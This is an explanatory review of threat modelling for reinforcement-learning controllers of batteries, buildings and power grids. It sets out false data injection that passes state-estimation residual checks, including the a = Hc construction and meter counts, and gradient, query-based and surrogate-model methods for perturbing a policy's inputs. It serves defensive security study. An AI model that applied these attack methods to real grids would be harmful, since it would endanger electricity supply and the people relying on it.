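# Threat Modelling for Learned Energy Controllers: Falsified Measurements, Adversarial Inputs and Compromised Communication

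## How a learned controller runs a battery, a building or a grid

A learned controller is control software whose decision rule comes from data or simulation, whereas engineers write a conventional controller's rule themselves. Researchers have built learned controllers to charge batteries, run heat pumps, hold voltages within limits and reroute power through transmission networks. Many use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and adjusts its rule to increase the total score over time. Interest has grown as solar panels, wind farms, home batteries and electric cars have made supply and demand harder to predict and increased the number of devices that need coordinating.

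A learned controller relies entirely on numerical inputs such as meter readings, forecasts, prices and messages from other devices. Anyone who can change these inputs may be able to change what the equipment does without touching the equipment or the software. Threat modelling is a structured way to identify who might do this, by what route and with what physical result. It starts with a description of how the system normally works.

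### One control cycle of a battery

*Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (Hussain, Samar and colleagues, 2026) uses a year of electricity data from a commercial site in Portugal with rooftop solar panels and adds a simulated battery that holds 200 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Every 15 minutes, a controller decides how fast to charge or discharge the battery.

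In an installed version of this system, meters would measure the building's demand and the solar panels' output, while the battery's electronics would report its state of charge, the share of its capacity that currently holds energy. A network would carry these readings to the controller, which would combine them with the electricity price and the time to form eight inputs: state of charge, price, demand, solar output, and four values that encode the hour and the day of the year. The learned rule turns these inputs into a single number between −1 and 1. Software converts that number into a charging or discharging power and limits it to what the battery can physically do. The inverter, which links the battery to the building's wiring, carries out the command. Fifteen minutes later, the new state of charge becomes one of the next eight inputs.

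The battery saves money by storing power bought at night for use at peak hours. Power at this site costs €0.09 per kWh at night and €0.20 at peak, and the battery loses 5% of the energy when charging and another 5% when discharging. Ten kWh bought at night cost €0.90. About 9.5 kWh reach the battery and about 9 come back out, replacing peak purchases worth €1.81. The site gains roughly €0.90, but it pays for the power hours before it sees the saving.

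A false value can enter at the meter, on the network, inside the controller or in the command on its way to the inverter. Because control runs in a loop, the resulting error lasts longer than the false reading itself. If a falsified reading shows a full battery as empty just before the evening peak, the controller may hold back power or try to buy it at high prices. The battery's charge will then be different from what it should be for the rest of the evening, even if later readings are accurate. The step that cuts commands back to physical limits helps only if it uses the true state of charge. If it uses the same false reading, it can let through a command to charge a battery that is already full.

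### State, observation, action, reward and policy

In reinforcement learning, the state is everything about the system that affects what happens next, and the observation is the part of the state that reaches the controller. *Gym-ANM* (Henry and Ernst, 2021), a simulator of local electricity networks, shows why the two differ. Knowing every power flow and battery level at one moment is not enough to determine how likely each level of demand is at the next, so the simulator's state also includes variables such as the time of day. In the Portuguese example, tomorrow's clouds matter a great deal, but no sensor on the site measures them.

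The action is what the controller does, here the charging power. The reward is the score that follows, and Hussain and colleagues used the cost of electricity in each quarter-hour, with a minus sign and multiplied by ten. The policy, written π, is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected cumulative reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t}\right]$$

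Here $r_t$ is the reward at time step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything uncertain (weather, demand, any randomness in the policy itself) when the policy π makes the decisions. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards.

The last parameter, the discount factor γ, can determine whether the controller makes a profitable trade. Over the 96 quarter-hours in a day, a saving keeps 91% of its weight with γ at 0.999, but only 38% with γ at 0.99. If the ten kWh from above are bought just after 22:00 and used just before 22:00 the next evening, a γ of 0.99 reduces the €1.81 saving to about 70 cents. That is less than the 90 cents paid, so even a perfectly trained policy would turn down the trade. Hussain and colleagues chose 0.999 for this reason.

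In current work, the policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable parameters. Engineers normally train it in a simulator because, as Henry and Ernst point out, training on real systems is often too slow and restrictive. The battery policy trained for 500,000 simulated steps, about 14 passes through the same year. After training, engineers can freeze the parameters and deploy the policy. A frozen policy that always responds to the same observation with the same action is easy to run and test, but it is also easy to study for an attacker who can watch it for long enough.

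Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* that the standard formulation contains no explicit physical constraints, such as line or voltage limits. Designers instead add penalties for violating these limits to the reward, and the policy learns to avoid violations in the situations that training covered.

### The alternative: model predictive control

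Model predictive control (MPC) chooses actions by solving an optimisation problem at each time step. It combines the latest measurements and forecasts with an explicit model of the system, made up of equations for the battery, the network and the limits of both, to find the best sequence of actions over, say, the next 24 hours. It carries out only the first action, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. MPC therefore needs more computation during operation than a learned policy, which does its heavy computation in advance and answers almost instantly. MPC also needs a model accurate enough for the solution to be useful.

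With the Portuguese battery, an optimiser with perfect knowledge of the future would have cut the year's bill by €7,734, or 24.6%. Hussain and colleagues also tested a crude form of MPC that planned only once a day and assumed each day would look like the one before. It achieved 99.2% of that saving. The learned policy raised the bill by €1,284 compared with having no battery, even though it was tested on the same year of data it was trained on.

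This result comes from one site with a fixed, simple tariff and one set of training choices. Hussain and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the lack of forecasts in the observation, a training run that may have been too short, and a reward that did not explicitly value saving energy for later. Henry and Ernst, however, report that two standard learning algorithms performed well against MPC on a small test network. Still, the case for a learned battery controller looks weak where a good model exists and prices follow a timetable, and whoever installs one there takes on its security problems for little benefit. The case is better where the optimisation is intractable, as it can be for the layout of a transmission grid.

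MPC does not protect against false data. Given a wrong state of charge, it will compute a plan that suits the false value rather than the battery's actual charge. But the limits still hold exactly within the plan, and an engineer can use the equations to work out how a given false reading would distort the result. A neural network has neither advantage, and its output can shift sharply in response to small changes in its input.

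### Four tasks and their simulators

Almost all experiments on attacks against learned energy controllers use a handful of open simulators, so they cannot test anything those simulators leave out.

CityLearn is the usual simulator for buildings and batteries. *CityLearn v2* (Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a controller can manage batteries, hot-water tanks, heat pumps and electric cars across a district, and is rewarded for lowering cost, emissions, discomfort or peak demand. Learned policies do reasonably well in it, but unevenly. In one 17-day test they cut energy costs by up to 6.7% more than hand-written rules. In simulated neighbourhoods they lowered average daily peaks by 8% in California and 42% in Texas, but in Vermont they did not learn to shift load at all. *MERLIN* (2023) used CityLearn to model 17 buildings with batteries and solar panels, and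 added a backup controller that stops a battery from discharging more than its building needs.

CityLearn does not model the grid. Except during a simulated power cut, it does not limit how much power each building can draw, so a simulated attack can raise bills, leave rooms cold or increase peak demand, but it cannot overload a cable. *GridLearn* (2021) partly addressed this by connecting many such buildings through a simulated local network in which their loads affect the voltage.

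Voltage regulation is the second task. Voltage drops along a power line as customers draw current, and straying too far from the nominal level can damage equipment. *PowerGym* (Fan, Lee and Wang, 2021) gives a policy control of capacitors that switch on and off, regulators with 33 settings, and batteries. The policy observes the voltage at every connection point and the status of each device, and it acts once an hour. The reward subtracts points for voltages more than 5% from nominal, for wear on the devices and for energy lost in the wires, so it penalises an overvoltage but does not forbid it. The test networks range from 13 connection points to about 8,500. They are public benchmark designs because, as Fan and colleagues explain, utilities keep their real layouts and control settings private. In Gym-ANM, a related environment, controllers turn down solar and wind output and schedule storage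 to keep a local network within its limits, and researchers can choose how much of the state the policy observes.

Grid topology control means changing the paths that power takes through a transmission network, by switching lines in and out or reconnecting them inside substations. It is cheap compared with paying power stations to change their output, but very hard to optimise. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* that no existing solver could handle the full problem. Marot worked at RTE, the French transmission operator, and the challenge grew into a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, held from 2019 to 2023. The later rounds used the Grid2Op simulator.

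A controller's score in these contests is the number of time steps before the simulated grid fails. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) uses the small grid from the first competition, which has 14 substations, 20 lines and 405 possible switching actions. A controller that does nothing lasts on average 10.5% of the full 8,064 steps, while the paper's best controller lasted 98.43%. This controller borrows from AlphaZero, the board-game program, and, somewhat like MPC, simulates several switching sequences before choosing one. Real transmission networks have thousands of nodes, so this result is not evidence that the method would work on them. The controller learned fastest when it observed only the loading of each line. Leaving out voltages and all other inputs gives an attacker fewer measurements to falsify, but it also gives the controller fewer measurements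 to check against each other.

The fourth task is running a virtual power plant, which is a large number of small batteries, cars and flexible appliances that an operator runs as though they were a single power station. This task has no standard simulator of its own. CityLearn comes closest, in a configuration where one central policy collects observations from every building and sends actions to all of them. Nweye and colleagues compare this to an energy aggregator, a company that pools customers' flexibility and sells it. But CityLearn does not model the grid, so it cannot show what happens to a network when thousands of devices act together on a bad command.

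### Where the controller sits in an industrial network

Engineers commonly describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies used the model to map where AI appears in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The table condenses their mapping from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

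| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing load or holding a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, including operators' screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, including archives of past measurements | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
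| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for office workflows, analysis of exported data |

According to the agencies, predictive models typically belong at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. A learned battery policy would run at level 1 if it sits in a box beside the battery, and at level 2 or 3 if it supervises many devices. Most of the listed uses below the business levels produce a warning, a forecast or a recommendation, and only some at level 1 act on equipment directly.

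The scheme fits a factory or a substation better than a house. A home battery controlled by a manufacturer's cloud service connects a level 0 device to something like a business network over the public internet, and for a threat model that path matters more than the level number.

### Describing the attacker

Two papers may both report a successful attack on a learned controller and have almost nothing else in common. Readers can compare such attacks by the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, perturbation budget and need for stealth. The 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues is useful here because it specifies all five.

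They consider two attackers. One wants to push the controller's action as far as possible from what it would otherwise have been, and the other wants to steer the system to a chosen condition, such as an uncomfortable room temperature or an unsafe frequency. Both can alter measurements on their way to the controller but cannot change the policy's parameters or touch the physical equipment. The grid still responds according to its true state, so false measurements cause harm only through the actions they lead the controller to take.

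Attackers vary in how much they know about the policy. At one extreme, a white-box attacker knows its internal parameters. At the other, a black-box attacker can only observe the policy or query it, which means submitting inputs and recording the outputs. Chen and colleagues reasonably assume a black box, because manufacturers guard their control software as a trade secret, and they call this a minimal-information attacker. That label seems to understate the attacker's access, which includes reading the controller's observations and querying it repeatedly to learn which way each input moves the output. Someone outside the operator's network would have to break in or obtain a copy of the policy to do the same.

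The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make to each measurement. With a budget of 5%, a true demand of 40 kilowatts can appear as anything from 38 to 42. Some studies instead limit how many measurements the attacker may alter and allow changes of any size to those.

To stay hidden, an attack must get past the operator's checks. In a transmission grid, the main check is built into state estimation, which infers voltages and flows from redundant measurements and flags readings that disagree with the rest. The size of a change does not settle whether it passes this check, because a tiny change can contradict a neighbouring meter and a large one can be consistent with all the readings around it. Chen and colleagues nonetheless treat a small perturbation budget as a guarantee that the attack stays hidden, as do many other papers.

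### What is in use

Machine learning is well established in grid operation for forecasting. The Texas grid operator ERCOT, which manages 90% of the state's electric load, had two forecasting tools in service when it published *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). They predict the charge of the batteries on its system and the demand of large flexible customers, up to a week ahead. A third tool, for finding the errors behind strange market prices, was still in development. The review lists reinforcement learning among the techniques used in the power industry, but none of the ERCOT tools it describes uses reinforcement learning, which appears for ERCOT only in a list of potential applications.

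The next step up is advice to human operators, much of it at the pilot stage. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory survey (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), reports that California's grid operator has been trying an assistant that reads outage reports and summarises their likely effect for control-room staff. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, July 2026).

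There is much less evidence for learned policies that act on their own. Stewart and colleagues write that researchers have "studied" reinforcement learning for battery dispatch and network switching, and that the industry still approaches full autonomy with caution. Their main example of a closed-loop success is a system at the utility Entergy Louisiana that predicts transformer failures from smart-meter data and has reportedly prevented 536 outages, in part by rerouting power automatically. They describe a learned predictor there, but do not say that a learned policy decides the switching. They also list several commercial products whose "AI" optimises the dispatch of battery and car fleets. Whether a learned policy or a conventional optimiser fed by learned forecasts makes those decisions matters a great deal for a threat model, but they do not say which it is.

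Two research papers from 2026 support the cautious reading. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes real-world deployment as limited, because standard algorithms give no hard guarantee against catastrophic actions and policies often fail on grids they were not trained on. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) adds two further obstacles, the amount of training data required and the need to perform well in rare emergencies. The two utility surveys date from August and September 2025, and the field changes quickly, so they may understate what vendors have since installed. This is particularly true of home batteries and car chargers, where a single company can update a whole fleet without asking a grid operator.

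The threat model should also include forecasts. A controller that schedules batteries, whether learned or conventional, uses the prediction of tomorrow's solar output as an input, so an attacker who can alter the forecast can influence the schedule without tampering with the policy.

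## Falsified measurements that pass the grid's own checks

Meters drift, fail and lose contact with the control room, so grid operators had to deal with wrong readings long before they had to deal with attackers. Their main tool is the consistency check built into state estimation, which catches most single faulty meters but misses groups of false readings that agree with each other. A learned controller that takes its inputs from the estimator then acts on those readings as if they were correct.

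### How state estimation finds a bad reading

In state estimation, the state of a grid is the voltage at every connection point. An alternating voltage has a size and an angle, which is how far its wave runs ahead of or behind the wave at a reference point. The sizes and angles together determine the power on every line. The estimator works backwards from measured power flows to the voltages that would produce them.

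A simplified version assumes that all voltages have the same size and looks only at the angles. (Engineers call it the DC model, although the grid carries alternating current.) The power on a line is then proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends, and the readings obey a linear equation:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the list of $m$ meter readings, $x$ contains the $n$ unknown angles, and $e$ contains the meters' errors. The matrix $H$ holds fixed numbers that depend on which points the lines connect and on the lines' electrical properties. A grid has more readings than unknowns, and this redundancy makes checking possible. The estimate $\hat{x}$ is the set of angles that fits all the readings best, with more weight on accurate meters:

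$$\hat{x} = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}Wz$$

The matrix $W$ contains those weights, $1/\sigma_i^2$ for a meter whose typical error is $\sigma_i$. The residual, $z - H\hat{x}$, is the gap between the actual readings and the readings the estimate implies. To test for bad data, the operator divides each meter's residual by that meter's typical error, squares the results and adds them up. If the total, $J$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$, at least one reading is probably wrong. When the meters have only ordinary random errors, $J$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom, so the operator can set $\tau$ to give a chosen rate of false alarms. After an alarm, the operator often discards the reading whose residual is largest relative to its expected size and runs the estimate again.

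In a simple example, two meters on the same line measure a flow whose true value is 1.0. The flow can serve as the single unknown, so $H$ is a column of two ones. Each meter has a typical error of 0.02, in line with the 2% noise that *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) treats as typical of grid measurements. The thresholds in the table allow 5% false alarms.

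| Readings | Estimated flow | Residuals | J | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 3.84 | Accepted |
| 1.2, 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1, −0.1 | 50 | 3.84 | Alarm |
| 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 3.84 | Accepted |
| 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 | 1.13 | 0.07, 0.07, −0.13 | 67 | 5.99 | Alarm |

If an attacker raises one reading from 1.0 to 1.2, the alarm goes off, although the operator cannot tell from two equal meters which one is wrong. If the attacker raises both readings to 1.2, there is no residual, and the operator believes the line carries 20% more power than it does.

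The last row adds a third meter with a true reading. The alarm sounds, but the true reading has the largest residual, so the usual procedure discards it and then accepts the two false ones. Power engineers knew about this problem from ordinary faults and call such readings interacting bad data. They developed better ways to identify the bad readings, but those methods still start from the same residual test.

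### Why consistent false data leaves no trace

The third row of the table is a small case of a general result. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, considered an attacker who adds a vector $a$ to the readings, so that the control room receives $z + a$. Suppose the attacker picks any error $c$ in the state and sets $a = Hc$. This is exactly the change that the meters would show if the state really had moved by $c$. The new estimate is

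$$\hat{x}_{\text{false}} = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}W(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The two $Hc$ terms cancel, so the residual is the same as before the attack. If the unaltered readings would have passed the test, the falsified ones pass too, however large $c$ is. With the two meters, $c = 0.2$ gives $a = (0.2, 0.2)$.

A stricter threshold does not help, because the test only checks whether the readings fit some possible state of the grid, and the falsified readings fit one as well as genuine readings would.

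The attacker can also exploit the tolerance that the test allows for ordinary meter error. In the two-meter example, the attacker could raise a single reading by up to about 0.055 without triggering the alarm, which would move the estimate by half that amount. In an expanded journal version of the paper under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) found that such attacks can introduce errors even where the attacker controls too few meters for an exact $a = Hc$. The errors were small for most state variables but considerably larger for a few in the biggest test grid.

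### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to know $H$ and be able to change the right readings. Liu and colleagues found that changing them ranges from nearly impossible to worryingly easy, depending on who chooses the meters.

An undetectable attack always exists if the attacker controls any $m-n+1$ meters, which is about 820 in a standard test grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters. An attacker who controlled a random 30% of the meters could construct an undetectable attack about 60% of the time in this grid, but only about 10% of the time in a grid with 118 connection points. An attacker who could choose which meters to control needed only four in every grid tested.

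The number is so small because each connection point has only a few neighbours. For a point at the end of a single line, changing the estimated angle affects four readings: the power drawn at that point, the power drawn at its neighbour, and the flow at each end of the line. An attacker typically needed around ten meters to introduce a specific error at a chosen point.

Knowing $H$ may be the harder part. Maps and satellite images show where the major lines run, as the 2009 paper points out, but the layout changes with maintenance and faults, and normally only the control room has the current version. Many meters are also inside protected substations. In 2011 Liu and colleagues concluded that such attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". They also expected experienced operators to notice some of the anomalies, but that safeguard is lost when a policy acts on the measurements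 without a person checking them.

### What weakens the attack

Power flow in a real grid is nonlinear. In the full equations, the readings are $z = h(x) + e$, where $h$ includes voltage magnitudes and reactive power, the part of the flow that moves back and forth without delivering energy. An attack designed with the linear model ignores both. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) describes such attacks as easy to detect if the operator uses the full equations, which it considers the most likely case in practice. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020), however, reports a detection probability of only 0.2 in one setting. The size of the attacks probably explains much of the disagreement, since the linear model approximates small changes well and large changes poorly.

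A better-informed attacker can use the nonlinear equations directly. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, a report for the engineering society IEEE, give the corresponding false vector as

$$a = h(\hat{x} + c) - h(\hat{x})$$

At the shifted state $\hat{x} + c$, the residual again equals the original, so an estimator that finds the best fit cannot end up with a larger $J$. Because $\hat{x}$ now appears in the formula, the attacker needs to know the estimated state, which *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) gives as one reason why the nonlinear attack is much harder. But the attacker may not need the state of the whole grid. In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015), Liang, Sankar and Kosut had their simulated attacker run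 a separate state estimation on a small part of the network, using only the readings from that part.

Each protected meter limits the attacker's choice of $c$. If the attacker cannot change meter $i$, the $i$-th entry of $Hc$ must be zero, which gives one equation that $c$ must satisfy. With enough independent equations, the only solution is $c = 0$, meaning no attack. This takes at least $n$ protected meters, and $n$ are enough if their readings alone determine the state. One is enough in the two-meter example. The 300-point grid needs about 300, over a quarter of all its meters, and the protection has to hold at every one of them.

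Errors in the attacker's model of the grid can also reveal the attack. If the attacker uses $\tilde{H}$ where the true matrix is $H$, the false vector contains an inconsistent part that depends on $(\tilde{H} - H)c$. This part grows with $c$, so a larger intended error is more likely to trigger the alarm. *Data Attacks on Power System State Estimation* (2017) calculates the resulting probability of detection. *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information* (2021) simulated an attacker who inferred the layout of a network with 14 connection points from data, and about 20% of the false readings exceeded the operator's limit. The attacker avoided these alarms by predicting the residual and withholding the attack when the prediction was too high.

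Secrecy about the grid's parameters now looks like a weaker defence than it did in 2011. Xiao and Weng trained a neural network on 1,440 simulated sets of past readings, giving it the general form of the power-flow equations but none of the grid's own line data. On test grids with 14 to 200 connection points, at least 95% of the false readings it generated passed a residual test set to a 5% false-alarm rate, so they passed at least as often as honest readings should. A learned detector that also checked for inconsistent readings let even more of them through. The attacker needs less knowledge of the grid but still needs write access across much of it, because the attack shifts every state variable at once.

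### From a false estimate to an overloaded line

Liang and colleagues also simulated how a conventional dispatch program, which finds the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line, responds to a false estimate. Their attacker makes demand appear to move between places without changing the total. The program adjusts the power stations to suit the apparent demand. Real demand has not moved, so the real flows differ from the planned ones, and a line can exceed its limit. If the attacker keeps falsifying the readings, operators do not see the overload.

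This was difficult even for an attacker who controlled every meter in a grid with 24 connection points. Operators would notice implausible changes in demand, so Liang and colleagues capped the apparent change at each point. With a 20% cap, the attacker could not change the flow on any of 38 target lines by more than 1%. With a 30% cap, the attacker could do so on 12 of them, but the grid had too much spare capacity for any to overload. Attacks caused overloads only after the researchers halved the capacity of every line. In one of those simulations, three other lines overloaded along with the target.

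A heavily loaded grid is therefore much more exposed than one with spare capacity. This matters for learned control because one reason to automate a grid is to run it closer to its limits. An attack can also do purely financial damage. Zografopoulos and colleagues note that if an attacker makes a line's capacity appear smaller than it is, the dispatch program will use more expensive power stations to avoid congestion that does not exist.

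### Controllers that read estimates and controllers that read sensors

A learned controller in a transmission control room could take the estimated state as its observation. It would then be exposed to attacks the estimator cannot detect, since an attack of the form $a = Hc$ delivers $\hat{x} + c$ to the policy. But the estimator would filter out part of any attack that does not have this form. In the two-meter example, raising one reading by 0.2 is the same as adding (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) to the two readings. The consistent pair moves the estimate by 0.1, while the contradictory pair leaves it unchanged and produces the entire residual. A policy behind the estimator would receive only the consistent part, along with an alarm if the alarm is connected to the controller.

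Many building and battery controllers have no such filter. The Portuguese battery controller described earlier has one reading each for the state of charge, the building's demand and the solar output. With one reading per unknown, $m = n$ and $H$ is a square matrix. The estimate then reproduces every reading exactly, and the residual is always zero, so it cannot reveal a false reading. An attacker needs to control only one meter and needs no knowledge of the grid. Where readings overlap, as with voltages at neighbouring points on a local network, the overlap helps only if software compares them.

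Bor, Marnerides and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Smart Energy Systems*, raised this concern for large fleets of small devices managed by machine learning, and used data from a real system to argue that such an attack is feasible. For batteries, Zografopoulos and colleagues model the reported energy as the true energy plus a malicious error and ordinary noise. If the report is too high, the controller may commit the battery to supplying power it cannot sustain during an outage. If it is too low, usable energy goes unused.

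They propose allowing an emergency action only when the gap between reported and true energy, as a share of total capacity, is below a limit. This gap is easy to calculate in a simulation, but the true energy is unknown in operation, so the rule needs an independent estimate of it. The battery's history could provide one. For example, charging a 200 kWh battery at 40 kW for 15 minutes, with a 5% loss, should raise its charge by just under five percentage points, so a report of a sudden drop would contradict the estimate.

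### Deceiving a sound controller and exploiting a policy

The dispatch program in Liang and colleagues' simulation chose the right plan for the demand reported to it, but the attacker had falsified that demand. A more capable controller working from the same data would have chosen the same plan.

An attacker can also exploit a neural-network policy itself, by choosing an observation perturbation that triggers a bad action. Suppose a building's demand is 40 kilowatts and the attacker reports 41. A sensible controller would respond to both values in much the same way, but a policy that responds erratically near that value might switch from discharging the battery to charging it at full power, which would be wrong even if demand really were 41.

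The two effects can occur together, and a comparison with an ideal controller separates them. Let $s$ be the true state and $s'$ the reported one. Let $C(s, a)$ be the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, including later consequences, and let $a^*(s)$ be the best action for that state. The policy π chooses $\pi(s')$, and its total loss is

$$C(s,\pi(s')) - C(s,a^*(s)) = \underbrace{C(s,a^*(s')) - C(s,a^*(s))}_{\text{deception}} + \underbrace{C(s,\pi(s')) - C(s,a^*(s'))}_{\text{the policy's own contribution}}$$

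The deception term is the loss an ideal controller would suffer by believing the false data. The second term is the loss this policy adds, including from mistakes it would make without an attacker. The second term can be negative, since a policy that ignores a sensor loses nothing when someone falsifies its readings.

Chen and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison by attacking two learned voltage controllers and a model predictive controller with the same 5% perturbation budget. On a grid with 39 connection points, the attack lowered the predictive controller's average reward from −1.41 to −2.44. The learned policies' average rewards fell from −1.42 to −8.21 and from −2.91 to −15.44. If the predictive controller's loss of about one point approximates the loss from acting on false data, most of the learned policies' losses came from the policies themselves. The approximation is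 loose, because the predictive controller used a simplified grid model and the attacker searched for different false values against each controller. Results for the worse policy also varied widely between test runs.

Chen and colleagues fed the false values directly into the controllers, without state estimation. An estimator might have stopped many of them, since values chosen to confuse a neural network need not agree with the physics of the grid. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe evidence for this from similar attacks on neural networks that detect false data. As the perturbations grew, they failed the estimator's residual test before they reliably fooled the network. Researchers have since designed perturbations that pass both checks, but doing so generally weakens the original attack.

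The distinction also determines which repairs can work. Retraining can make a policy less erratic, but it cannot enable the policy to recognize a full battery when the only charge reading it receives is empty. That problem requires either a second source of information or a limit on what the controller may do when it has only one.

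## Small input changes that alter a learned policy's decisions

An attacker who wants to exploit a policy's sensitivity to small input changes has to find the changes that move its action furthest. At each time step, this means solving

$$\max_{\delta}\; d\big(\pi(s+\delta),\,\pi(s)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is the list of true inputs, $\delta$ is the list of errors the attacker adds, and $d$ measures how far apart two actions are. For an action such as a charging power, Chen and colleagues use the ordinary distance between the two values. For a choice among fixed options, they compare the probabilities the policy gives each option. The constraint keeps the errors within the perturbation budget ε. In most of the experiments below, $\|\delta\|$ is the largest single error, so the attacker may shift every input by up to ε at once.

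### How small errors add up

The simplest possible policy multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Errors in the inputs then change the action by

$$\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i \;\le\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

The attacker reaches the maximum by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight.

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) describes attacks on a battery policy that takes 31 inputs. Suppose a linear policy had the same number of inputs, all on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights that average 0.5 in size. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.03 could move the action by up to 31 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.465. If −1 means discharging at full power and 1 means charging at full power, this would turn an order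 to discharge at 30% into an order to charge at 16.5%. Each reading would still look normal on its own, since an error of 0.03 is 1.2 degrees on a temperature scale that spans 40 degrees.

Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides the sign of each error and all the weights are equally large, the typical change in the action is 0.015 × √31, or about 0.08. The chosen errors change the action 5.6 times as much. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be about 32 for a policy with a thousand inputs. A controller that passes a test with random sensor noise may therefore still be very sensitive to chosen errors, particularly if it reads many sensors.

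For small changes around any one observation, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear function. The weights of that function are the network's gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. These weights can be very large at some observations. Unlike the fixed weights above, they also vary from one observation to the next, so the attacker has to work out new errors at each time step.

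### How an attacker finds the errors

A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient directly from the policy's parameters. The attacker then moves every input a small step in the direction that helps, and repeats:

$$s^{(j+1)}=\operatorname{clip}_{[s-\varepsilon,\;s+\varepsilon]}\Big(s^{(j)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(s^{(j)})\big)\Big)$$

The function $L$ expresses the attacker's goal, such as the distance $d$ above, and $\eta$ is the step size. Clipping pulls back any input that has moved beyond the budget. The fast gradient sign method takes one large step, while projected gradient descent takes repeated steps. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) uses both to falsify the voltage readings of a learned controller.

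An attacker without the parameters can estimate the gradient by querying the policy. Chen and colleagues raise one input slightly, lower it by the same amount, and compare the results:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}\approx\frac{L(s+h\,e_i)-L(s-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ selects the input being tested. Each step takes two queries per input, or 62 for a policy with 31 inputs. The estimate can be rough, because the attack uses only its sign. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, finding the errors for one time step took less than half a second on average, which is fast enough to attack a controller that acts every few minutes or every hour.

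The third method needs no queries. The attacker records the policy's observations and actions for a while, trains a second neural network to imitate the policy, and calculates the gradient of the copy. Broda-Milian and colleagues, who call this a snooping attack, point out that anyone able to change the observations can probably read them too. Because the copy is imperfect, the attacker usually has to add larger errors to the observations to achieve the same effect.

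### Changing an action is not the same as causing harm

A battery that charges at 3 kilowatts for an hour instead of the intended 4 can make up the difference in the next hour at little cost. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes reinforcement learning different from image recognition, where an attacker needs only a single wrong answer. A policy is trained to maximise its total reward over many steps, and the effects of false inputs can build up along the way. The paper gives the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. The agent can recover from heavy interference on open ground, but the same interference may make the crossing impossible.

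The hour before the evening peak is a critical time for a battery, and an attacker who understands this can leave most readings alone. Broda-Milian (2024), in *The ART of CityLearn*, the thesis behind the battery study, describes "strategically timed" attacks, which alter inputs only when it matters.

Researchers therefore also measure adversarial regret, which is how much worse a controller performs under attack than without one. Regret can be small even when the attack changes nearly every action.

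The same distinction applies to forecasts. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) shows this for factories that shift production to hours with cheap power. In the simulation, a neural network predicts the next day's German electricity prices, and a conventional optimiser uses the prediction to schedule production. The attacker falsifies the network's inputs, mainly the forecasts of wind and solar output. One attack made the predicted prices as wrong as possible, and the other tried to invert the day's price curve so that expensive hours looked cheap.

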